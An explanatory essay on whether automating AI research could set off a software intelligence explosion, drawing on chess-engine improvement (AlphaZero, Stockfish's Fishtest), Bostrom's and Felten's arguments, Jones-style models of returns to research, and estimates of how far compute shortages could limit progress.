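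The formula, the size of the network and the rules of the search stay the same from the first game to the last. Silver and colleagues set all of these beforehand and used nearly the same settings for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The network outputs only move probabilities and a forecast, and it has no way to use them to rewrite the training program. After millions of games it plays far better chess but still learns in the same way.

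AlphaZero therefore meets only part of the condition in Good's argument. Better play produces better training games, so each version of the network helps to make the next. But for an intelligence explosion, the ability that improves has to include the ability to design improvements, and skill at chess doesn't. It doesn't even carry over to similar games; *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well. People wrote the learning method, which worked for all three games.

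AlphaZero's training loop also ran into diminishing returns. The program passed Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, and the remaining 400,000 built the modest lead it showed in the matches. Part of the reason may be that draws compress ratings among strong programs, as Silver and colleagues note.

The finished AlphaZero network was apparently unable to learn everything its search could find. In results from Ruoss and colleagues, it played at least 478 points better with search than alone. The network's fixed size may be part of the explanation. When Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate Stockfish, going from 9 million parameters to 136 million added 234 points, and going to 270 million added another 40. They suggested that closing the remaining gap might require a different design or better training methods. Only AlphaZero's developers could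 make such changes to it.

### How Stockfish's developers find improvements

Stockfish improves through a slower loop that includes people. A developer proposes a change, and a system called Fishtest plays the changed program against the current one on computers lent by volunteers. If the new version scores well enough, the developers adopt it. Together, these changes made Stockfish 18 up to 46 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 17, and Stockfish 19 up to 44 points stronger than Stockfish 18.

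Stockfish supplies some of its own improvement. Its *Fishtest Mathematics* describes an automatic tuning method that changes many numerical settings slightly at once and uses game results to decide which way to move them. Ruoss and colleagues report that Stockfish 16's network learned from scores that an earlier version gave to positions. But developers choose which settings to tune and how to train the network, so game results mostly inform decisions that people make.

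Chance limits how small an improvement this evidence can reveal. Near equality, the slope of the Elo formula is

$$\frac{\ln 10}{1600} \approx 0.00144,$$

so one extra Elo point raises the expected score by only 0.00144 per game. Suppose the result of a game has a standard deviation of 0.4, which corresponds to draws in about a third of games. The standard error of the average score over $n$ games is then $0.4/\sqrt{n}$. For a gain of $g$ Elo points to equal two standard errors, the number of games has to be

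$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.4}{0.00144\,g}\right)^2 \approx \frac{309{,}000}{g^2}.$$

| Gain to detect | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 10 Elo | 3,100 |
| 4 Elo | 19,000 |
| 2 Elo | 77,000 |
| 1 Elo | 309,000 |
| ½ Elo | 1.2 million |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many games. These numbers are optimistic, because a change truly worth 2 points would score above the two-standard-error threshold only half the time. The test would need about 174,000 games to pass 84% of such changes.

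Fishtest saves games by stopping a test as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction, and by analysing games in pairs, which gives more precise results from the same number of games. Small improvements still take many games to detect. In *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1*, Ajedrecista found by simulation that halving the difference a stop-early test has to resolve makes the average test about four times as long. In *SPRT questions*, Blass describes a real test that was still undecided after 233,707 games, with 38,339 wins, 37,483 losses and the rest drawn. The change was very probably an improvement, with an implied gain of about 1.3 points, but the test was designed to distinguish no gain from a gain of 4.5 on its own scale, and the result was not close enough to either to settle it.

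As changes get smaller, the number of games needed to test a series of them with the same combined gain grows even faster than the number needed to test one. Suppose a release gains 44 points from 22 changes worth 2 points each. Testing those changes takes at least 1.7 million games. If developers can find only one-point changes, they need twice as many changes and each takes four times as many games to test, so the same gain requires at least 13.6 million games. Both totals exclude the games spent testing ideas that fail.

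Some improvements are easier to verify without playing games. *Useful data* estimates that making Stockfish 1% faster adds about 2 points in very quick games. Detecting that gain from game results takes tens of thousands of games, but if the change doesn't alter the program's choices, a developer can simply time the program.

### Where the comparison with research breaks down

Chess is unusually well suited to this kind of improvement because its rules don't change, so programs can keep getting better at the same task. In research, solving one problem often changes which problem is worth working on next, and skills that helped with the old one may be useless for the new one.

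Chess programs can also be tested quickly. If a very quick game takes half a minute, 77,000 games take about 27 days on one processor core and less than 40 minutes on a thousand. The games don't depend on one another, so adding processors shortens the test almost in proportion, which isn't true of a training run that takes weeks.

Quick tests can still be misleading. In measurements from *Useful data*, version 14 needed about six times as long as version 17 to play equally well in very quick games. When version 17 had six times as much time as in those games, version 14 needed about 16 times as long as version 17. The quick games correctly showed which version was stronger but greatly understated the difference. An AI laboratory takes a similar risk when it tests an idea on a small model before using it on a large one, and it lacks the resources to check every case at full size.

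The result of a chess game is exact, and nobody has to judge how much a win is worth. Individual moves are harder to assess. Anderson and colleagues restricted their study to simple endings because, elsewhere, even the best programs can't guarantee which move is correct. Chess programmers get around this by counting the results of whole games, but a laboratory would usually have far too few research projects for that. If project results varied as much as game results do and each project took a week, detecting an advantage as small as 2 Elo points would take 77,000 projects. A laboratory running a thousand at a time would need about a year and a half.

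## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder to find?

Developers of a mature chess program have to work harder for each further gain, and researchers in an AI laboratory also tend to use up their easiest ideas first. But when AI systems do the research, each improvement also adds to the research effort. Progress speeds up if the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't. For decades people argued about which effect is larger mostly from analogies, and more recently some have tried to estimate it from data.

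### Effort divided by difficulty

In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the problem as a ratio. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group commentary on that chapter, gives it as

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

Bostrom expected optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, to rise once machines reached human level, first because success would attract money and later because the machines would do most of the work themselves. He expected recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, to stay level or fall, since a project could, for example, buy more hardware or have its machine quickly read everything on the internet. He concluded that superintelligence would probably follow within minutes to years, though he didn't rule out decades.

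The ratio is true by definition, so it predicts nothing until we specify how effort and difficulty change as intelligence grows. Suppose effort is proportional to intelligence. If difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If difficulty rises with the square root of intelligence, growth is quadratic, and if it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear.

Bostrom gives weaker reasons for expecting low difficulty than for expecting more effort. One objection in the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 6* is that spare hardware and unread text can each speed up progress only once, and a project would probably have used both on its way to human level. The point about text has since held for language models, which learn from much of the internet long before they can do a researcher's job.

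Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) argued for rapid growth, using evidence from human evolution. Natural selection enlarged brains from about the size of a chimpanzee's to three or four times that size within a few million years. Yudkowsky saw no sign that each further gain in intelligence had needed more selection than the last. But this evidence concerns how genes build brains, over one range of intelligence, and a laboratory can't use it to work out how many researchers it needs to halve the cost of training a model.

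The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expected progress to come from many small improvements throughout the economy, with no single project outgrowing the rest. He also asked why other tools that help improve themselves hadn't improved explosively. His example was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart's proposal to use computers to build a rapidly self-improving set of tools.

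One answer is that most loops in which a product helps its makers improve it are very weak. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the faster engine saves them 0.05% of their working time, so they make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. The loop becomes strong only when the product does most of its makers' work.

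Even a large increase in effort may do little to speed up progress. *Superintelligence 6* compares public funding for renewable energy research, which jumped around 1980 after the oil crisis, with several measures of progress in the technology. Progress shows surprisingly little relationship to funding, and some of the progress curves are almost straight.

### Felten's logarithm

In 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Over more than thirty years, computing power and algorithm performance had grown exponentially, while the Elo ratings of the best chess programs had risen only linearly. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were similar, with exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bringing only linear gains in its design skill.

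He assumed that intelligence $I$ grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k \ln I.$$

If a machine's rate of progress is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, a machine with an intelligence of a million units improves only twice as fast as one with a thousand, because the logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand. Over a long time $T$, intelligence grows roughly as $T \ln T$, only slightly faster than a straight line.

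The conclusion depends on what a skilled designer adds. In Felten's equation, design skill determines how many units of intelligence the machine gains each year. Skill could instead determine the percentage it gains:

$$\frac{1}{I}\frac{dI}{dt} = k \ln I.$$

Ord analyses this second equation, though not as a reply to Felten. Its solution is a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Machines that follow different equations end up far apart even if they all start at 10 units and initially grow by 10% a year.

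| What design skill determines | Intelligence after 50 years |
|---|---|
| Units gained per year (Felten's equation) | 90 |
| Nothing: growth stays at 10% a year | 1,500 |
| Percentage gained per year | 590 million |

In both equations, the designer has the same diminishing returns, with skill rising only as the logarithm of intelligence. Chess ratings can't show which equation is right, because they are logarithms of playing strength and measure how well a program plays, not how much a good designer improves a machine. Felten called the matter a question for computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing power problems require. He found strongly diminishing returns "very plausible", but presented this as an expert's judgement rather than a result.

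### The standard model

Economists usually model something with a clearer unit than intelligence, such as algorithmic efficiency. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of how research raises productivity, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to software. With $A$ for efficiency and $L$ for research labour, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

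The constant $\theta$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if $\lambda$ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.6 if $\lambda$ is 0.7, because some researchers repeat one another's work or wait for one another's results.

The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas become scarce. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate:

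$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve. A laboratory with a fixed staff would then improve by the same absolute amount every year, and by a smaller percentage each time. To keep the percentage constant, it would have to keep hiring. The growth of $L^{\lambda}$ must exactly offset the growth of $A^{\beta}$, so

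$$\lambda \times (\text{growth rate of } L) = \beta \times (\text{growth rate of } A).$$

The returns to research, $r$, are the ratio of the two exponents:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of } L}.$$

If research labour grows at a steady rate, cumulative research grows at the same rate, so $r$ is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If research labour grows by 5% a year and $r$ is 2, efficiency grows by 10% a year.

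### When AI systems supply the labour

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the effect of automation with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers its efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two copies. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third eighteen, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. As in the speed explosion, progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

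The same thing happens in Jones's model when the amount of research labour is proportional to efficiency. Let $L = cA$, where $c$ depends on a fixed stock of chips. Then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

The growth rate rises with $A$ if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, which is the same as saying that $r$ is greater than 1. It falls if $r$ is less than 1, and stays constant if $r$ is exactly 1. If $\lambda$ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes

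$$2^{(1-r)/r}$$

times as long as the one before. The following figures assume that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| Returns to research, $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 296 days | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 150 days | 300 days |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 105 days | 144 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 73 days | 80 days |

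With $r$ at 1.4, the model reaches infinite efficiency after 167 days, so it must stop being accurate before then. With $r$ at 0.7, progress slows from the start, but efficiency still grows 32-fold in under ten months. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to a year's improvement in leading AI systems when they wrote, which also came partly from rapidly growing compute.

Progress speeds up only if $r$ is above the threshold, but the length of the first doubling can matter more in the short run. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, $r$ is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Although progress slows, efficiency doubles about 30 times in the first year. If $r$ is 1.4 and the first doubling takes six months, progress speeds up, but efficiency doubles only twice in the first year.

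Duplicated effort makes successive doubling times differ less, without moving the threshold. In general, each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the last. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 changes this factor from 0.82 to 0.91 when $r$ is 1.4, and from 1.35 to 1.16 when $r$ is 0.7. Duplication also limits the initial jump in speed. If automation multiplied the number of researchers by 1,000, progress would at first be 1,000 times as fast with $\lambda$ at 1, but only 32 times as fast with $\lambda$ at 0.5.

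Papers on this model use different notation. Combining the powers of $A$ gives $dA/dt \propto A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$, and Ord calls this exponent $r$. With $\lambda$ at 1, returns of 1.4 correspond to 1.29 in Ord's notation, and returns of 0.7 correspond to 0.57. The threshold is 1 in both notations, because the exponent exceeds 1 exactly when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. Cunningham and colleagues call the exponent a total elasticity and split it into two parts. The first, $1-\beta$, is the effect of existing technology on further discoveries, and past estimates put it below 1 in both software and older industries. Acceleration therefore requires the second part, $\lambda$, which enters only when AI systems do the research.

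All this assumes a fixed stock of chips. If compute instead grows at a steady rate $n$ and $r$ is below 1, efficiency eventually settles at a growth rate of

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\,n.$$

If $r$ were 0.7, efficiency would grow 2.3 times as fast as compute. A laboratory below the threshold can therefore sustain rapid progress, but only while it keeps getting more compute from outside.

### Estimates from the economy and from chess

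The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. For the United States as a whole, the paper estimates that $\beta$ is about 3.1, assuming $\lambda$ is 1, which makes $r$ about 0.32. If AI systems faced the same returns, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last, and there would be no explosion.

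Erdil and colleagues show that dividing the growth rate of productivity by the growth rate of research effort gives nearly the same answer. From 1948 to 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues had estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average pay of highly educated men. Erdil and colleagues also fitted a version of the model that includes random variation to the same data and found an $r$ of about 0.25.

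They also found that the data could barely support an estimate. Productivity and the number of researchers had both risen so smoothly that their correlation was 0.974, so 67 years of data gave about as much information for separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$ as three independent observations would. Their best estimate of $\lambda$ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8. They couldn't rule out that $\lambda$ was zero, in which case the number of researchers would have had no effect on productivity.

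A forecast can be wrong even if its estimate of $r$, the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$, is right. When research effort has grown smoothly, the data can be enough to estimate the ratio but not $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but $\lambda$ determines how much difference a thousand times as many researchers would make, and there is no historical example of such a sudden increase.

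Better data exist for Stockfish, whose developers record every test they run and the Elo gain from each improvement. Erdil and colleagues converted the Elo gains into equivalent gains in compute and measured research effort by the number of tests. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, gives their estimate of $r$ as 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so Epoch AI regards the result as weak evidence against runaway growth.

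The estimate of $r$ depends heavily on how rating points are converted into doublings of compute. Erdil and colleagues used a formula in which each doubling adds about 99 points, while Hippke's experiment with the 2013 version of Stockfish found an average of 63 points over three doublings. Neither figure holds at every speed. At 63 points per doubling, the same rating gain would represent about 1.6 times as many doublings of efficiency, which would raise $r$ to 1.3. So even in the field with the best records, the choice of conversion can move the estimate across the threshold.

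The choice of input is also open to question, because tests combine human ideas with donated computing time. Using the number of developers instead would have given a different $r$ if that number had grown at a different rate from the number of tests.

### Estimates for AI software

Most other fields lack such detailed records. Erdil and colleagues estimated $r$ for four of them using a single average rate of progress for each field, the number of people publishing on the subject, and broad initial assumptions.

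| Field | What improved | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | Speed of the algorithms | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Compute needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | Amount of experience needed for training | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | Speed of the algorithms | 3.5 |

All four central estimates exceed 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI gives more weight to the Stockfish result.

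The number of copies a laboratory can run depends on how much compute a finished model uses, but the vision figure measures the compute needed to train one. Eth and Davidson argue that the two kinds of efficiency improve at similar rates. In one set of image recognition measurements, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. The reinforcement learning figure is less relevant, because a method that learns from less experience may use more compute.

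Eth and Davidson start from 1.4 and adjust it upward twice. The vision figure leaves out improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and software that lets a model use tools, and they think including these might double $r$. It also leaves out new abilities that no saving in compute would capture, which they think might double it again. They count a new ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to research output as running twice as many copies. Their best guess for $r$ is between about 1 and 4, with high uncertainty in both directions.

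These adjustments rest on rough judgements. Improvements made after training also require researchers, so counting those improvements as output without counting the growth in the number of those researchers as input would make $r$ too high. There is also no way to measure how many copies a new ability is worth.

Eth and Davidson also make a broader comparison across many families of algorithms. They divide the median improvement on large problems, 28% a year, by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an $r$ of about 4. But nearly half of the families had hardly improved at all, so the median lies close to the boundary between those families and the ones that did improve, and a slightly different selection could have changed it greatly. Eth and Davidson advise being especially cautious about this result.

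The choice of whom to count can matter even more. Efficiency in computer vision doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Dividing that rate by the 7% growth in programmers would give an $r$ of nearly 14. Counting every programmer as a vision researcher is too broad, but counting only vision researchers leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose techniques helped vision. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow counts in a new field can grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a low base.

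Eth and Davidson's case for an explosion also requires that the software have enough room to improve. At the physical limits of a fixed stock of chips, $r$ must fall to zero, since no amount of research could improve the software further. They argue that the first fully automated researchers are unlikely to be near those limits. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations between birth and productive adulthood. The largest AI training runs of early 2025 used close to $10^{26}$. If the two kinds of operation are comparable, just matching the efficiency of human learning would improve the software about a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings. In the earlier example with $r$ at 1.4, seven doublings would take about four months.

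Eth and Davidson add that progress could be fast at first, because the chips used to train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They guess that with a similar number of automated researchers, efficiency might double every month or two instead of about every six months. But they allow that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

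### Why growing compute makes the estimates uncertain

All these estimates of software progress come from years when compute was growing quickly. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in researchers attributes all the progress to the researchers, including discoveries that depended on running more or larger experiments. An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have more researchers but no more experimental compute, so its returns could be much lower than the historical ratio.

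To see how much lower, suppose that useful research effort is

$$E = K^{a} L^{1-a},$$

where $K$ is experimental compute and $a$ is its share. A 1% increase in compute then raises effort by $a$%. If AI systems increase $L$ while $K$ stays fixed, the condition for acceleration changes from $r > 1$ to

$$(1-a)\,r > 1.$$

The estimate of $r$ also changes, because research effort has grown at a different rate from the number of researchers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes growth rates, based on AI laboratories, of about 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency. Its preferred value of $a$ is about two-thirds, but other values give very different estimates of $r$ with the same growth rates.

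| Compute's share of research effort, $a$ | Estimated $r$ | Returns when only labour grows, $(1-a)r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 16% | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 67% | 0.96 | 0.32 |

If compute contributed nothing to research, the laboratories would be well above the threshold. With a compute share of just 16%, they would be at the threshold, and with a share of two-thirds, their returns would match those that Bloom and colleagues found for the whole American economy. The table assumes that each experiment keeps using the same amount of compute. If better algorithms proportionally reduced the compute each experiment needs, the same chips could run more experiments, and the middle column would apply instead.

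Compute's share is hard to estimate from historical records because laboratories added staff and computing power during the same years. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* therefore suggests randomly assigning compute budgets to research projects. If teams of similar ability made nearly as much progress with a tenth of the compute, compute's share would be small and the higher estimates of $r$ would be more credible.

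## Could a shortage of computing power hold improvement back?

AI researchers can rarely predict whether a change to a training program will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the results. A laboratory with a million digital researchers would have far more ideas than one with a thousand people, but with the same chips it couldn't train any more models to test them.

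Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. This suggests that OpenAI found the work worth paying for, but it doesn't show how much slower its research would have been with half the compute.

Cunningham and colleagues treat compute for experiments, inference and training as separate possible bottlenecks. A laboratory can often use the same chips for all three, so a chip running a digital researcher isn't available for that researcher's experiments.

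### The ceiling on unlimited labour

Extra researchers can partly make up for missing compute. They can look for bugs before an experiment runs, or discuss ten ideas at length and test only the best two. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use about $\sigma$% more compute per researcher.

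Let $K$ be experimental compute and $L$ research labour, both set to 1 at the start. With equal weights on the two, useful research effort is

$$E = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

When $\sigma$ is 0.5, this simplifies to $2/(1/K + 1/L)$. If $K$ stays at 1 while labour grows without limit, $1/L$ shrinks to zero and effort approaches 2. For any elasticity $\sigma$ below 1, effort approaches a ceiling of $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$.

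| Elasticity, $\sigma$ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

The elasticity matters much more once labour has grown a great deal. Ten times as much labour roughly doubles effort in the first row and quadruples it in the last. With a thousand times as much labour, effort in the last row is more than a hundred times that in the first.

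Epoch AI has argued that a shortage of compute would soon stop an intelligence explosion, using an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.7, AI software could improve at most six times as fast as it does today. Estimates from other parts of the economy give limits between 2 and about 100 times today's rate.

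These ceilings depend on giving compute and labour equal weight, so that 1% more of either initially helps by the same amount. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* favours a weight of two-thirds for compute, which lowers the ceiling from 5 to 2.6 when the elasticity is 0.7. A weight of one-third raises it to 13.

A laboratory could slightly raise the ceiling that computing power sets on its progress by moving chips to experiments as its digital researchers take fewer chips to run. If half its chips were running experiments at the start, this could at most double its computing power for experiments, and so at most double the ceiling. Buying more chips would raise the ceiling further, as far as chip factories and power supply allow.

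Once effort reaches its ceiling, the laboratory is like one with a fixed staff. Its software keeps improving, but more and more slowly if ideas get harder to find.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, the usual threshold for $r$ applies. If it is exactly 1, the stricter threshold applies, with $r$ multiplied by labour's share of research effort. If it is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

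### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 model underlies the estimates of $r$, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), written with Christopher Tonetti. They call the problem "weak links". Production takes many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so making some of them almost free raises total output only until the remaining tasks hold it back. In AI research, running experiments could be the weak link.

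Forethought doubts that the economic estimates carry over to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital often varied by a factor of only about two, whereas automation could raise the ratio of researchers to chips a thousandfold or more. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And AI researchers can test an idea at a thousandth of full size, which has no equivalent in a factory.

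Elasticities also tend to be higher over long periods. Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because people need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of workers and machines. A factory that gains workers but no machines can't do much with them at first. Forethought expects that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, because they might need experiments to find out which new methods work.

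Forethought's preferred range for the elasticity runs from about 0.83 to 1. At 0.83, effort can rise at most 32-fold, a ceiling Forethought expects to matter little in the early stages of an explosion. But an elasticity below 1 reduces the gains long before effort reaches the ceiling. A thousand times the labour raises effort about tenfold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32-fold at 1. With 100,000 times the labour, the increases are 20-fold and 316-fold.

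### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If laboratories keep their costs as low as possible, then

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant},$$

where $w$ is the average wage and $p$ the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. By this estimate, labour and compute substitute for each other easily.

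But a useful experiment may need more compute as the best models get larger. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

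We can't tell from the data which version is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They used a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every laboratory in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. Using a fixed ratio also puts the same training figures on both sides of the second equation, which guarantees much of its close fit.

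Epoch AI's 90% estimate implies a very different division of OpenAI's compute in the same year. The difference may just come from how trial runs were classified, since a large run that never leads to a released model could count as either training or research.

There is some evidence for each version. Adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changes the estimated elasticity, which shouldn't happen if compute by itself were the right input. On the other side, Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so fewer near-frontier experiments are now possible. If research depended on those experiments, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did.

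The first estimate also changes with smaller choices. Whitfill and Wu get 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they use only data from 2020 onward, and 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the second result as similar. That is true for a moderate increase in labour, because an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling at about 300 with equal weights. But 0.89 is below 1, while the first estimate is above it, and in their model this difference decides whether acceleration can sustain itself. The staff figures also include people who don't do research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources.

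### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

Another explanation for the steady progress is that growing compute made existing ideas more valuable. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the sources of these efficiency gains.

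Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with one innovation removed at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed. Most of the innovations made less than a twofold difference. Together, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as it was with the LSTM, an older kind of network. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so estimates made that way can greatly exaggerate progress.

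They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind current language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early transformer had cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

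The gain from the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding on how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data, also depends on scale. The rule makes little difference to small models, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it improved efficiency 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88% of the gains the researchers could explain, or about 10 of nearly 12 doublings. For a training run about a millionth as large, all innovations combined might yield only a 20-fold gain.

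If a laboratory stopped adding chips, it would keep these gains, but they would stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that share the same advanced transformer design. The efficiency of the series improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a plain transformer, because every model has the same twofold advantage over the plain transformer. Estimates of $r$ based on an old reference point may therefore count gains from growing compute as the work of researchers.

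A shortage of compute could also prevent researchers from recognising a good idea. Before the Chinchilla rule, many followed a rule that Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020, based partly on small models. The two rules work about equally well at the scales tested for the older rule, but the Chinchilla rule is better for large models. A laboratory limited to small experiments could have gone on using the older rule.

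The exact figures are uncertain. The largest models Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, tiny by 2023 standards, and extrapolating that far would turn a small error in the trend into a large one. They also left out most improvements in training data, and everything after 2023, including the training of models to reason at length.

Finding an idea may take far less compute than benefiting from it. The experiments reported in the original transformer paper took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, on one machine with eight chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nine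 took almost no compute, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and need only a short test.

Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation. He left out failed ideas, later tests on larger models, and innovations that companies kept secret. The real requirements are therefore higher, though researchers could probably have managed with fewer experiments if compute had been scarce.

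### Getting more from each experiment

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways for digital researchers to cope with a fixed stock of chips. One is to run smaller experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If every experiment could be a thousand times smaller, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed reduction in experiment size does not affect whether acceleration can sustain itself. To affect that, experiments would have to keep shrinking relative to the best models, and small experiments can mislead, as the Chinchilla rule's history shows.

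Better researchers could also choose more carefully which ideas to test and stop failing experiments early. Suppose one idea in a hundred works. A laboratory that tests every idea needs a hundred experiments for each success. If its researchers can reject nine-tenths of the bad ideas by thinking, without losing any good ones, it needs about eleven. Perfect judgement would reduce this to one, making the research a hundred times as productive as testing every idea. Any further gain would have to come from experiments that use less computing power or from better ideas.

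As algorithms improve, experiments at a fixed level of ability also need less computing power. The same chips can then run more experiments as the number of digital researchers grows, which raises the limit that computing power sets on progress. Eth and Davidson give the extreme case of algorithms so efficient that anyone could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop.

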